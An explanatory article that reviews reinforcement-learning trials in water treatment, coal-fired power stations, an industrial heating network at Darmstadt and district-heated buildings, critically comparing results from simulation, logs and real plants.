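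The sensors don't measure many of the things that affect the readings. Janjua and colleagues mention snow accumulating upstream, run-off from farms, and fires in the town that suddenly draw a lot of water. Two moments can therefore look identical in the data but develop differently. To give the software some memory, the team added a running average of each reading to its inputs, along with 14 values that describe the operating mode.

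The software learned general value functions (GVFs). An ordinary value function in RL predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. A GVF predicts the same kind of sum for any signal, such as the pressure on the filter:

Gₜ = oₜ₊₁ + γoₜ₊₂ + γ²oₜ₊₃ + … = Σⱼ γʲ oₜ₊₁₊ⱼ, with j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here o is the sensor reading and γ is the discount factor. The GVF is the expected value of Gₜ, given what the software knows at time t. With one reading a second and γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, and about 63% of that total falls on the next 100 seconds. If the reading stayed at 0.6 forever, G would be 60. If the pressure is about to climb, G rises before the reading does, so it is useful as a warning.

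The software uses temporal-difference learning. After each new reading, it moves its previous prediction towards the sum of that reading and γ times its new prediction. The update resembles Q-learning but doesn't search for the best action, so it estimates what will happen if the plant keeps operating as usual.

In the main experiment, a neural network trained on four days of data from November 2022, then made predictions through the fifth day while continuing to learn from each reading. Its predictions of filter pressure followed the true sums closely. The network predicted the jump in pressure during a maintenance clean but got its shape wrong. A repeat with data from May gave similar results.

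The team compared the GVFs with a more familiar kind of forecast, which predicts the reading exactly 100 seconds ahead. They divided each method's squared error by the variance of the quantity it predicted, so a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. GVFs had the lower error on all five sensors, but the results appear only as box plots without numerical values. Some of the advantage could also come from GVFs predicting a weighted sum over many seconds, which is smoother than a single reading and so probably easier to predict.

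A longer experiment tested whether the software needs to keep learning after training. The team trained it on data from 1 to 23 November, used the following week to choose settings, and tested it on the first week of December. Readings were now ten seconds apart, so the predictions reached roughly 17 minutes ahead. One copy of the network stayed fixed and another kept learning. At the start of December, both copies' predictions of water temperature and filter pressure were far off. Only the copy that kept learning closed the gap, and it did so quickly. A fixed network had predicted well in the five-day experiment, presumably because the river had hardly changed overnight.

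Janjua and colleagues write of "deployment", but their system only made predictions and did not control anything. They replayed stored readings in their original order. They call this equivalent to predicting live, and they are right, because a forecast doesn't change the water. A replay cannot test a controller in the same way, since a chemical dose different from the recorded one would have changed the later readings.

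### How fast should the software keep learning?

Software that continues to learn needs a learning rate, the size of the correction it makes after each error. If the rate is too low, the software adapts too slowly to seasonal changes, and if it is too high, new corrections overwrite what it has learned. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried to choose the rate from logs alone, using more than two years of data from a pilot filtration unit in Drayton Valley, Alberta.

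They built a substitute for the plant from its recorded data. Given the current readings, the program finds similar moments in the record, picks one and continues with whatever came next. It can generate thousands of steps this way without leaving conditions that actually occurred. Two neural networks trained to predict one step ahead did much worse, and tended to break down after about 50 to 100 steps when fed their own predictions.

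With a week of data, tests on the stitched-together records generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but seasonal change was harder to handle. From a year of data ending in March 2023, the team used the first six months to train an agent, which again only made predictions, and the other six to build the substitute plant. They then tested the agent on later months. Very small corrections worked well in April, but their results got worse as the test period moved further from the training data. The substitute plant showed that some adaptation would be necessary, but it could not reproduce the conditions of a particular month. Records from a whole year were not clearly better than records from one week.

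### Dosing chemicals on the pilot unit

The Alberta group had already tried control on the Drayton Valley pilot plant, in experiments described in Liu (2022), *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, and supported by the town and the company ISL Adapt, among others. The pilot has 473 sensor values and an automatic membrane test at about 4:30 a.m., so it is probably the plant used in the prediction study. It takes the same river water as the town's main works but sends its output to the drain, so a bad decision could not endanger drinking water.

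The agent controlled the dose of polyaluminium chloride, a chemical that makes solids clump together. Operators set this dose by treating several samples of river water with different amounts and choosing the amount that leaves the water clearest. They then tend to add extra for safety. The agent could instead raise, lower or hold the dose every three seconds.

The first version of the reward penalised chemical use and any turbidity above the legal limit. In each of five runs in the winter of 2021, the agent learned to cut the dose to zero. This was the best policy under that reward, because the river was clean enough for the filtered water to meet the limit without the chemical. A fixed rule of never dosing would have scored just as well. But the reward didn't account for the chemical's role in removing organic matter, which would otherwise use up the chlorine that disinfects the water.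 Liu learned from the plant's engineers and operators that free chlorine is also strictly regulated.

The second version added organic carbon to the reward as a rough stand-in for free chlorine, which made the task much harder. A change of dose takes about 30 minutes to start affecting the organic carbon in the filtered water, and around three hours to have its full effect. The agent makes a decision every three seconds, so it makes about 600 decisions before the first effect appears. It did not improve in a single run of about ten hours.

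Liu then lengthened the interval to three minutes, which cut the delay to ten decisions, and the reward rose. Liu warns that luck or cleaner river water may explain the increase. There was only one run, and no other controller was tested for comparison.

Liu used a year of logs to choose the learning rate for the second version, but the agent started from random behaviour and learned on the pilot itself. Liu names the lack of training on logs as one likely reason for the poor result, and suggests offline RL as a next step.

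### Why training on logs goes wrong

Offline RL can apply the Q-learning correction to each step in the log until the estimates settle. The correction uses max Q(s′,a′), the estimated value of the best action in the next state. This term causes trouble because the maximum covers every possible action, including those no operator ever took in that state. The neural network estimates the values of those untried actions by extending patterns from other situations.

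Suppose the river is slightly cloudy and an agent must choose one of four doses. All the figures are invented. "True value" is the return a dose would actually produce, which nobody knows in advance.

| Dose | Times in log | True value | Estimate from log | Penalty | Estimate after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 300 | 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 11 | 10.9 | 0 | 10.9 |
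| 6 | 40 | 12 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 11.3 |

The estimates for the recorded doses are nearly right. The estimate for dose 1 is far too high because operators used such low doses only in clear water, where they were cheap and worked well. Without the penalty, the policy chooses dose 1 based on an estimate of 15, but the actual result is 2.

The error then spreads to the estimates for familiar actions in familiar states. If a recorded step earned a reward of 1 and led to this state, with γ = 0.9, its value should be 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, but the correction pushes it towards 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. An agent learning on the plant would eventually try dose 1, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Repeating the training on a log doesn't help, because the log never supplies that result.

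Estimates of an action's value can be too high or too low, but choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favor those that are too high. Researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the new policy may encounter combinations of state and action that are poorly represented in the data.

The usual remedy is to make unfamiliar actions less attractive. In the table, each estimate is reduced by a penalty that is larger for actions that are rarer in the log. Dose 6 now has the highest estimate, and it is in fact better than dose 5, the operators' usual choice. The value passed back to the earlier step becomes 1 + 0.9 × 11.3, or about 11.2, which is slightly too low but much closer to the true value than before.

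The result depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for dose 6 were 2 instead of 0.5, the policy would go back to dose 5 and merely copy the operators. The penalty would also have excluded dose 1 even if that dose had really been worth 20, and no one could have detected the mistake from the log.

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes another approach, "one-step" methods, which first estimate how well the plant's historical operation performs from each state and then improve on it once. Because these methods do not repeatedly update value estimates for unrecorded actions, errors do not build up over many rounds, though the improvement step can still favour an action with little data behind it.

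### DeepThermal: advice for coal-fired power stations

The best-documented use of offline RL in a utility is DeepThermal, which Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report installing at four large coal-fired power stations in China. In such a station, mills grind the coal to powder, and fans blow it with air into the burner at 20 to 48 places. Too little air leaves some coal unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. Operators balance the air supply largely by experience, using dozens of valves and other controls. Most modern units already turn 90 to 94% of the coal's energy into useful heat.

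The team trained on one to two years of records from each station and left out older data because the equipment had since changed or worn. They began with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, then merged similar ones to leave 100 to 170 inputs and 30 to 50 actions. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, this usually gave one to two million records. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and the reduction of nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, at 0.2. The team counted violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature in a separate score.

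Even a log this size records only what the operators usually did, so the team also used it to train a model of the combustion process. The model is a neural network with three linked parts, which simulate coal grinding, burning and steam production. The agent could use it to try actions that the operators had not, but the model's predictions could be wrong, so the team checked each one in two ways.

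First, the program adds small random disturbances to the model's input and repeats the prediction. If the results scatter widely, it discards the prediction. Then a second network estimates how common the input's combination of state and action is in the log. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program divides the reward by 1 + κd, where d is the shortfall and κ sets the severity of the penalty. Otherwise the reward is unchanged. With κ = 5, the value in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The agent trains on a mixture of real records and the predictions that pass the first check.

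This is less strict than penalising everything the model produces. When the team tested the method on simulated walking robots, a permissive setting of the first check worked better with one set of recordings and a stricter setting with another, so the right strictness depends on the data. Researchers can try each setting on the simulated robots and keep the best, but comparing settings at a power station means experimenting on the boiler.

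DeepThermal works in advisory mode. A screen in the control room shows the current value of each control, with the recommended value below it, coloured by how much the two differ. Zhan and colleagues describe the system as deployed for "control", but a person decides whether to apply its recommendations.

The team measured efficiency before and after operators began to follow the advice. Most of these tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and the longest about two. Figures are available for two stations:

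| Station | Output during test | Largest rise in efficiency, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

Rises of this size would be valuable, since the team estimates that half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each figure is the highest efficiency reached during the test minus the starting value. Even if efficiency only fluctuated around a constant level, the highest reading in an hour would almost always be above the first.

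Other measurements suggest that combustion did improve. In the 200-megawatt test at Langfang, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat escaped, and nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%. In the 300-megawatt test, unburnt carbon in the ash dropped from 0.56% to 0.38%. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced so many improvements.

The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from the advice. There was no comparison period in which the same operators watched the boiler just as closely without it, and an attentive crew might have found some of the gain unaided. Tests of an hour or two also cannot establish a yearly saving, because coal, demand and shifts vary over the year. Alternating days with and without the advice over several months would have been far more informative.

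Zhan and colleagues say that the system passed acceptance checks by industry experts at all four stations, and that engineers can retrain it every few months as equipment wears. They don't give fuel figures covering weeks or months or say how often operators followed the recommendations.

### Newer tests on real equipment

The longest test of offline RL on working equipment was in a related industry, data-centre cooling. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre, with cooling-energy savings of 14 to 21% and no violation of safety or operating limits. The lead researcher also led DeepThermal. The result is encouraging for heating utilities because a cooling plant resembles a heating network in some respects, with pumps, fans and slow changes in temperature. It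 is much weaker evidence for grids, where a fault can spread within seconds.

Two agents in the process industries learned first from logs and then from the plant itself. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one that controls temperatures in an industrial distillation column. It trained on historical records, including the irregular adjustments typical of manual operation, and kept learning in use. The other controlled acidity in open tanks for growing algae. It learned from the records of a PID controller, then updated itself daily on the real tanks, and held the acidity closer to its target with less control effort. The logs gave both agents a reasonable starting point, but their final performance also depended on new data, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with the logs alone.

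Some teams have chosen not to train on operators' records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane. According to Janjua and colleagues, the team avoided offline training on operators' data because the operators had tried too narrow a range of actions.

### Why a log cannot prove that a new policy is better

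A utility would like to know how much a new policy will save before letting it run anything, but the log covers only the baseline's performance in the field. Off-policy evaluation methods try to estimate the new policy's performance from this old data. The process-industry survey describes them as a promising way to reduce the risk of deployment. There are two main approaches, and both are limited by what the log contains.

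One option is to train a model on the plant's log and run the new policy in it. The model is least reliable where the policy departs from past practice, which is where any gain has to come from. Testing the model on a held-back part of the log is a useful check on its predictions, but that part records the same operators making the same kinds of choices, so it does little to test the model on different ones.

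The other is to look for stretches of the log in which the operators happened to do what the new policy would have done, and to give those stretches more weight. The results are real, but there may be few of them. Suppose the policy makes a decision every half hour and agrees with the operators 90% of the time, independently at each step. They would agree for a whole day on 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%, of days. That is roughly two days a year, too few to tell whether a saving of 5% is real. If the old controller is a fixed rule that always responds to the same readings in the same way, the log may contain no example of a different response.

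Even a large log can mislead when operators act on information that the sensors do not record. An operator who hears that a storm is coming may raise the chemical dose before the river turns cloudy. High doses then precede cloudy water in the data. A learning algorithm may therefore treat the extra chemical as useless or even harmful, and more years of the same records would strengthen that error.

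Utilities can make their logs more informative by deliberately varying setpoints a little, within safe limits and at times unrelated to weather or demand. The logs would then include the effects of settings that operators would not otherwise have chosen. But this is already a small experiment on the plant, and it supports conclusions only about the range of settings the utility tried.

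## The same controllers tested in simulation and on a real heating network

Few teams have made all four measurements needed to calculate the simulation-to-reality gap. The Darmstadt team made them on its heating network. Lademann and colleagues report that the agent cut operating costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by about 4% on the real plant.

The network belongs to the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory has three thermal networks at different temperatures, and the team chose this one because the weather hardly affects it, which makes experiments repeatable. The factory can use the electricity from its two gas engines or sell it to the grid. The storage tank has vacuum insulation to limit heat losses.

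### Building and checking the simulator

The agent trained on a model written in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems with equations. The model includes both the equipment and its control programs, from supervisory rules to local control loops, so the agent can send commands through the same interface in the simulator as on the plant.

A model like this contains quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast a tank loses heat. The team adjusted selected parameters, each within a fixed range, until the simulation matched measurements from the real network. In an earlier paper on their software framework, Lademann and colleagues compared the simulated and real networks over 24 hours, with the existing controller running both. The simulated network used 13.3% less electricity and 11.6% less gas than the real one. For the version used in the experiment, the errors over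 two days were 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

These errors are fairly small, but energy totals over two days are a lenient test because they can match even when the timing is wrong. For example, gas use over the day may still match if the simulated water is too warm in the morning and too cool in the afternoon. Several parameters also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

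A small percentage error in simulated energy use can also produce a larger percentage error in net cost. In an invented example, the network burns gas worth €120 a day and produces electricity worth €40, so its net cost is €80. If the simulator underestimates gas use by 5%, it puts the gas cost at €114 and the net cost at €74, which is 7.5% too low.

### Action mask and fallback

The rule that an engine must run for at least three hours is built into the way the agent chooses. At each step, the neural network gives every one of the 81 combinations of actions a score z. It normally picks combination a with probability

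p(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over all combinations b. An action mask limits the sum to the permitted combinations and gives the others a probability of zero. If one engine started less than three hours ago, the mask removes every combination that would switch it off, which leaves 54. If both engines started recently, 36 remain. Three hours is 60 decisions, so starting an engine commits the agent for a long time, even if demand drops soon afterwards.

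The fallback protects against extreme temperatures but does little to keep the water near its 70 °C target. That target applies at the top of the buffer tank, while the fallback's lower limit applies in the middle and is 45 °C in production mode (40 °C when the factory only heats its building). The water can therefore be several degrees too cool for hours without triggering the fallback.

A training episode could end early, with a penalty, but a trial on the plant continued after a fallback to rule-based control. Any time spent under that control counted towards the agent's result.

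### The results

In simulation, both controllers ran for 90 days with identical demand and starting conditions. At the plant, each ran for three days. The team kept the production mode, the heat demand and the rest of the factory's electricity use the same for both, but could not give them the same starting temperatures.

To compare runs of different lengths, Lademann and colleagues used five measures that do not grow with the length of the run. The supply shortfall is how far the water at the top of the buffer tank falls below its target temperature, ignoring any excess. Efficiency is the useful heat and electricity produced, divided by the gas and electricity consumed. The average time an engine runs after each start is used to indicate wear, since frequent starts and stops shorten an engine's life.

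| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, plant | RL, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh (lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply shortfall, °C (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Efficiency, % (higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average engine run, hours (higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh (lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
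| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The next table gives the agent's gain over the rules in simulation and on the real network, and the difference between the two. A plus sign means the agent did better.

| Measure | Gain in simulation | Gain on the plant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | +1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Supply shortfall, °C | +0.2 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
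| Efficiency, percentage points | +2.4 | −2.3 | 4.7 |
| Average engine run, hours | −11.2 | −0.4 | −10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | +23.9 | +3.8 | 20.1 |

The agent outperformed the rule-based controller on cost, supply and efficiency in simulation, but did worse on all three at the real plant. It still produced less CO₂ there, though its advantage was only about a sixth as large as in simulation.

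The shortfall in supply is the most serious result, because the network exists to deliver hot water. Letting the water cool a little can sometimes save fuel, and a factory might accept that trade, but the agent delivered cooler water at a slightly higher cost. The total reward, which penalises temperature shortfalls, was about three times as bad as under the rules.

The agent's engine runs compared better with the rules' on the plant than in simulation. They were 11.2 hours shorter than the rules' in simulation but only 0.4 hours shorter on the plant. Lademann and colleagues nevertheless include wear among the measures on which RL was less promising on the plant. The improvement is weak evidence, though, because the agent used only one of the two engines, and a single engine can fit no more than six runs of 10.8 hours into three days.

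### Which controller did the simulator misjudge?

With the agent in control, efficiency was 72.1% in simulation and 72.4% on the real plant. But for the existing rules, the simulated efficiency was 5 percentage points too low. Testing only the agent on the plant would not have revealed this error.

The pattern was reversed for supply. The rules had the same 1.1 °C shortfall in both settings, so nearly all of the gap came from the agent. For cost, the errors for the two controllers added together, because the agent cost 1.4 cents more per kilowatt-hour on the plant than in simulation and the rules cost 0.5 cents less.

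Errors in the simulator may not be the only cause of these differences, because the 90 simulated days included a wider range of conditions than three days on the plant could. Simulating the same three days, starting from the temperatures measured in the tanks, would separate the effect of the conditions from that of simulator errors. The team has published the material for such a check in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, which contains the experimental results and minute-by-minute records of heat demand, electricity demand and energy prices from August 2024 to December 2025.

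### How the agent ran the network

The agent behaved much the same in simulation and on the real network. It kept the storage tank in constant use, frequently switching between charging and discharging, and it never started the second engine.

This strategy keeps the network stable. Because water constantly moves in and out of the storage tank, it acts as an extension of the buffer tank, and the larger combined volume heats and cools more slowly. But a tank that keeps switching between charging and discharging cannot store the afternoon's heat for later, and leaving the engine unused when electricity is expensive means losing revenue. Lademann and colleagues note that the agent did not exploit the changing prices.

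Good timing therefore cannot explain most of the simulated 18% saving. Higher efficiency explains only a little of it, since going from 69.7% to 72.1% cuts the energy needed for the same output by about 3%. The rest probably came from dividing the work differently between the boiler and the engines, which also need maintenance. Engine runs in simulation averaged 4.4 hours, not far above the three-hour minimum that the mask enforced.

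Lademann and colleagues give three connected reasons why the agent ignored prices:

- It received no forecasts, so it could not see a favourable period coming.
- The reward may not have encouraged long-term savings enough, given its weights and the delay between a decision and its payoff.
- The discount factor gave later rewards too little weight.

These reasons explain why the agent made poor use of the storage tank both in simulation and on the plant, but not why it lost its advantage when it moved to the plant. Lademann and colleagues attribute that loss to the simulator, which did not match the plant closely enough despite the calibration.

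Constant switching may have made the mismatch worse. Each time the tank changes from charging to discharging, pumps and valves have to respond and the water flow changes. Small errors in simulating these changes could add up over a day. The simulator could also have been more accurate under the rules than under the agent, which ran the network very differently.

### How far ahead the agent could look

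The discount factor γ implies a rough planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans about 100 steps ahead. At Darmstadt, that is only five hours, much shorter than the daily price cycle.

Suppose charging the storage tank at noon costs an extra €3 immediately and earns €10 at 8 p.m., 160 steps later. The amounts are invented.

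| γ | Approximate horizon | Weight-adjusted value of the €10 | Result after the €3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 hours | €2.00 | −€1.00 |
| 0.998 | 25 hours | €7.26 | +€4.26 |
| 0.9997 | 7 days | €9.53 | +€6.53 |

Charging the tank makes a profit of €7, but an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would calculate a loss, even with a perfect forecast of the evening price.

Raising γ makes learning harder because each decision's estimated value then depends on hundreds or thousands of later steps, in which demand and prices are unpredictable. The Darmstadt team tuned γ along with the other training settings rather than setting it by hand, and judged the results by the undiscounted total reward. This tuning can still select a short-sighted agent if more far-sighted ones don't learn well in the time available.

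Longer time steps would also extend the horizon. With hourly decisions and γ = 0.99, the horizon would be about four days, but the agent could not correct a falling temperature until its next decision. The team chose three-minute steps to keep the simulation fast and the learning problem simple, and did not examine whether steps of this length missed anything important in the network.

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step. Lademann and colleagues consider this attractive for a plant that runs continuously, but note that researchers have hardly explored it.

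### How much three days can show

A tank that is hot when a trial starts supplies heat that adds nothing to the trial's measured cost. Over 90 days this makes little difference, but over three it could noticeably change the cost per kilowatt-hour. The three-day trial was also shorter than the agent's training periods, which each lasted a week.

A cost difference of 0.3 cents is therefore too small to establish that the agent was more expensive than the rules. There is stronger evidence that the agent failed to deliver the promised 18% saving, which would have reduced the rules' plant cost to about 6.8 cents. The agent's cost was 8.6 cents. Starting conditions alone are also unlikely to explain such a large difference in supply temperature.

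The site was favourable in some ways, because it has far more sensors than a typical industrial plant and the team could control demand during the trials. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in factories that have to meet production targets.

However, the team gave the RL agent no forecasts and only some of the available measurements, reflecting what an ordinary plant can provide. It also limited each unit to two temperature settings instead of a continuous range, which made operation more stable but ruled out some possibly better choices. A different agent might have done better on the same network, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against RL as a whole.

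### Earlier trials at the factory

Heiko Ranzau had already used RL on the factory's heating and cooling equipment during doctoral research, and published the program code and selected results in *Anwendung von DRL zur Betriebsoptimierung industrieller Energieversorgungssysteme* (2024). *Künstliche Intelligenz für Energietechnologien und Anwendungen in der Produktion (KI4ETA)* (Ioshchikhes, Grosch and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a research project that ended in November 2024, describes trials from this line of work. Ranzau and Lademann were both on the team.

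The team compared several methods of training the agent to handle differences between the simulator and the plant. The most promising was domain randomisation (training on many altered versions of the simulator), with selected parameters varied according to a normal distribution.

Over 100 simulated days, the agent's total costs were 27% lower than the conventional controller's. Most of the reduction came from switching costs, which fell by more than half, while energy costs did not fall. Switching must therefore have made up roughly half of the conventional controller's total costs, so the 27% depends heavily on the cost the team assigned to each switch. Ioshchikhes and colleagues suggest that a different cost function could also save energy.

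The agent then ran the real equipment in three 24-hour trials. It kept control throughout two of them. In the third, it failed to keep the temperatures within their limits, and the conventional controller took over automatically. A trial counted as a success if the agent stayed in control for the full day, which is a much lower standard than saving money. The failure shows why the fallback was necessary, even for an agent that had trained on varied simulations.

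Before the trials, the team compared simulated and real temperatures over 24 hours. The general behaviour matched well, but individual deviations accumulated over time. This is consistent with the later experiment, in which the errors in energy use were small but the error in supply temperature was large.

The team also tried giving an agent a forecast of electricity demand, based on an optimiser's energy-saving production plan for the factory. The agent kept the heating and cooling supply stable, but production did not follow the plan exactly. Forecasts could help with the price problem in the later experiment, but they also introduce errors.

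### Comparing RL with planning methods

The later Darmstadt project also tested model predictive control (MPC) and market-based control, both in simulation and on the real heating network. In market-based control, pieces of software bid against each other. The team used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices and the auction matches them to decide who supplies heat and who takes it.

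The field results for MPC are especially useful for judging RL because, if MPC also lost its simulated advantage on the plant, inaccurate models would be a likely common cause. Otherwise, the problem would be more likely to lie in how the RL agent learned or the information it received. In their analysis of the challenges, Lademann and colleagues give figures only for RL and rule-based control. The runs with MPC and market-based control are in the published data set and belong to a companion study, *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*.

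The earlier project had compared RL with a planning method on other equipment at the factory, a battery combined with a flywheel. These were meant to supply electricity when demand was high, because the factory pays extra for peaks. In simulation, a mathematical optimiser that planned from a forecast covered all the peaks, while a simple rule used up the stored energy before the largest ones. The RL agent did not find a good strategy. Ioshchikhes and colleagues suggest that it may have had too little data or training, or unsuitable settings.

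When the team connected the RL agent to the real battery and flywheel, it created peaks instead of removing them. The test was mainly meant to check that commands reached the equipment, which they did. The agent had already performed poorly in the simulator, so unlike the heating experiment, this test doesn't show a simulated gain failing to carry over.

Ioshchikhes and colleagues also tried to make the simulator of the battery and flywheel more accurate by adding neural networks that predicted its errors. The typical error in the flywheel's power fell from 4.0 to 1.0 kilowatts, but the battery's only fell from 1.5 to 1.4. They dropped the method because they did not consider the overall improvement significant and it made the simulation much slower.

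A planner did run real equipment elsewhere in the project, at a refrigerated warehouse. Each day it scheduled the compressors and fans for the next four days in 15-minute steps, using the cold store itself to store energy. The real temperatures followed the predicted ones well. Frequent replanning had the advantage that each new schedule accounted for any difference between the two, so model errors did not have to build up from day to day. The trial did not compare the planner with RL.

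Planning methods also had practical problems. For another company in the project, a student developed an MPC system to run the heating and make better use of solar power. In tests on past data, it reduced the electricity drawn from the grid by 39%, but technical problems prevented a live test.

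## Field trials measured against a baseline

At Darmstadt, each controller ran the real network for three days. Trials elsewhere have lasted months, long enough for the weather, occupants and equipment to change. A longer trial gives a steadier average, but these changes make controllers harder to compare, because a building or plant can follow only one at a time. Researchers have to estimate how much it would have used under the other controller, and their choice of method can change the result by more than the controller does.

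### A heating season without a simulator

*Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) describes a trial by researchers at Lund University in which an RL system controlled several buildings on district heating, all in normal use, for a full heating season. The system learned on the buildings themselves, without a simulator, pre-training, calibration or added sensors. It also responded to flexibility signals, which are requests for buildings to change their demand when that would help the network.

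Learning from scratch would be reckless on a power grid, but it is less risky in a heated building. The walls and floors hold heat for hours, so a few poor choices by the controller need not make anyone cold. Moshari and colleagues report that the occupants stayed comfortable and peak demand fell.

The buildings used 29.7% less heat than a baseline drawn from several earlier years, but only 7.9% less than in the previous year, which was warmer.

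Suppose the multi-year baseline was 100 units of heat, so the trial season used 70.3. If that was 7.9% less than the year before, the year before used 70.3 / 0.921, or about 76.3. If both percentages describe the same buildings and the same metered heat, consumption was already almost 24% below the baseline a year before the trial. An RL system that started in the trial season cannot have caused that drop. Warm weather probably explains part of it, and changes to the buildings or to how people used them could explain more.

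The 7.9% figure compares the trial season with the previous year, which was warmer, so the buildings should have needed more heat during the trial. If nothing else changed, the controller's real effect was larger than 7.9%.

### How a mild winter creates a false saving

A hypothetical building illustrates the size of these errors. It uses 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat each winter for hot water, plus 0.1 MWh for every degree-day. Degree-days measure how cold a winter was by adding up how many degrees each day's average outdoor temperature fell below a threshold, such as 17 °C. The weather-corrected saving compares the heat used with what the old controller would have needed in the same winter.

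| Winter | Degree-days | Heat used, MWh | Apparent saving | Weather-corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier winter, old controller | 3,000 | 360 | | |
| Mild winter, new controller has no effect | 2,600 | 320 | 11.1% | 0% |
| Cold winter, new controller saves 10% | 3,300 | 351 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Mild winter, no effect, but new windows | 2,600 | 294 | 18.3% | 8.1% |

In the first mild winter, a useless controller appears to save 11.1%. In the cold winter, most of a real 10% saving disappears.

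Dividing the heat by the number of degree-days, a common shortcut, can also mislead. The useless controller would then appear to increase consumption by 2.6%, because hot water takes as much heat in a mild winter as in a cold one.

Moshari and colleagues corrected for weather in two better ways. One was analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which in its simplest form fits an equation such as

E = a + bT + cD + error

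to the daily readings. Here E is the heat used in a day, T is the outdoor temperature, and D is 1 on days under the new controller and 0 on the others. The fitted value of c is the change in daily heat use at the same outdoor temperature. The other method compares periods with matching temperatures directly, so it doesn't depend on a straight-line relationship between heat and temperature.

Either method would remove the false saving that comes from a mild winter, but not the one that comes from the new windows, which in the example is 8.1% even after a perfect weather correction. The same applies to new tenants, repaired valves or a caretaker who turns down the heating. Daily readings don't help much because such changes usually last all winter, so two hundred days from one season are closer to one observation than to two hundred separate tests.

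The weather correction makes it unlikely that temperature alone produced the Lund result, but it cannot show that the RL system caused the whole saving. The 7.9% figure is the safer starting point because fewer other conditions are likely to have changed in one year than in several.

The trial also found that water left the buildings 3.85 °C cooler than before. District heating companies want a low return temperature because each litre then delivers more heat. If a building previously cooled the water by 40 °C, an extra 3.85 °C would let the network deliver the same heat with about 9% less water. The drop is useful evidence that the heating ran better, though repairs or rebalanced radiators can also lower the return temperature.

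A measured saving also depends on how good the old controls were. Most buildings regulate their heating by outdoor temperature alone, according to AlphaGalileo's *Why your building is often too hot, or cold*. Without using AI, researchers at KTH in Stockholm reduced a six-storey Swedish building's energy use by 13% by also taking account of sunshine, occupancy and airflow. A real saving over the usual heating controls therefore does not by itself show that a building needs RL to achieve it.

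### A year in Grenoble

*Experimental insights on CIRLEM* (Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-year trial in Grenoble, France, in which two of the Lund researchers, Javanroodi and Nik, also took part. The trial covered eight rooms at a university, including offices, a laboratory and a classroom. The team first tested the RL algorithm in simulation. Like Q-learning, the algorithm estimated the value of possible actions, and it kept learning while it ran the equipment.

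The software could change setpoints every 15 minutes, and the building management system then held them. It could not command valves or compressors directly. The supplier's controls protected the equipment, for instance by changing pump speeds gradually, which delayed the effect of the software's changes. Occupants could also override a setpoint from a screen in each room.

Overall energy use was 18% below the baseline. Cooling demand fell by 32% but heating demand by only 5%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the effect on heating. The baseline was predicted from earlier data, and an error of a few percent in that prediction could account for most of the 5% saving in heating.

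Hosseini and colleagues list several shorter trials in buildings. In one, by Kurte and colleagues, an RL controller for home heating and cooling cut costs by around 30% in simulation and by up to 21% in a real building. The gap is about 9 percentage points, or more if 21% was the best of several results. In an office building trial, heating demand fell by 16.7% compared with the old control rules, and in a school trial, energy use fell by almost 33%.

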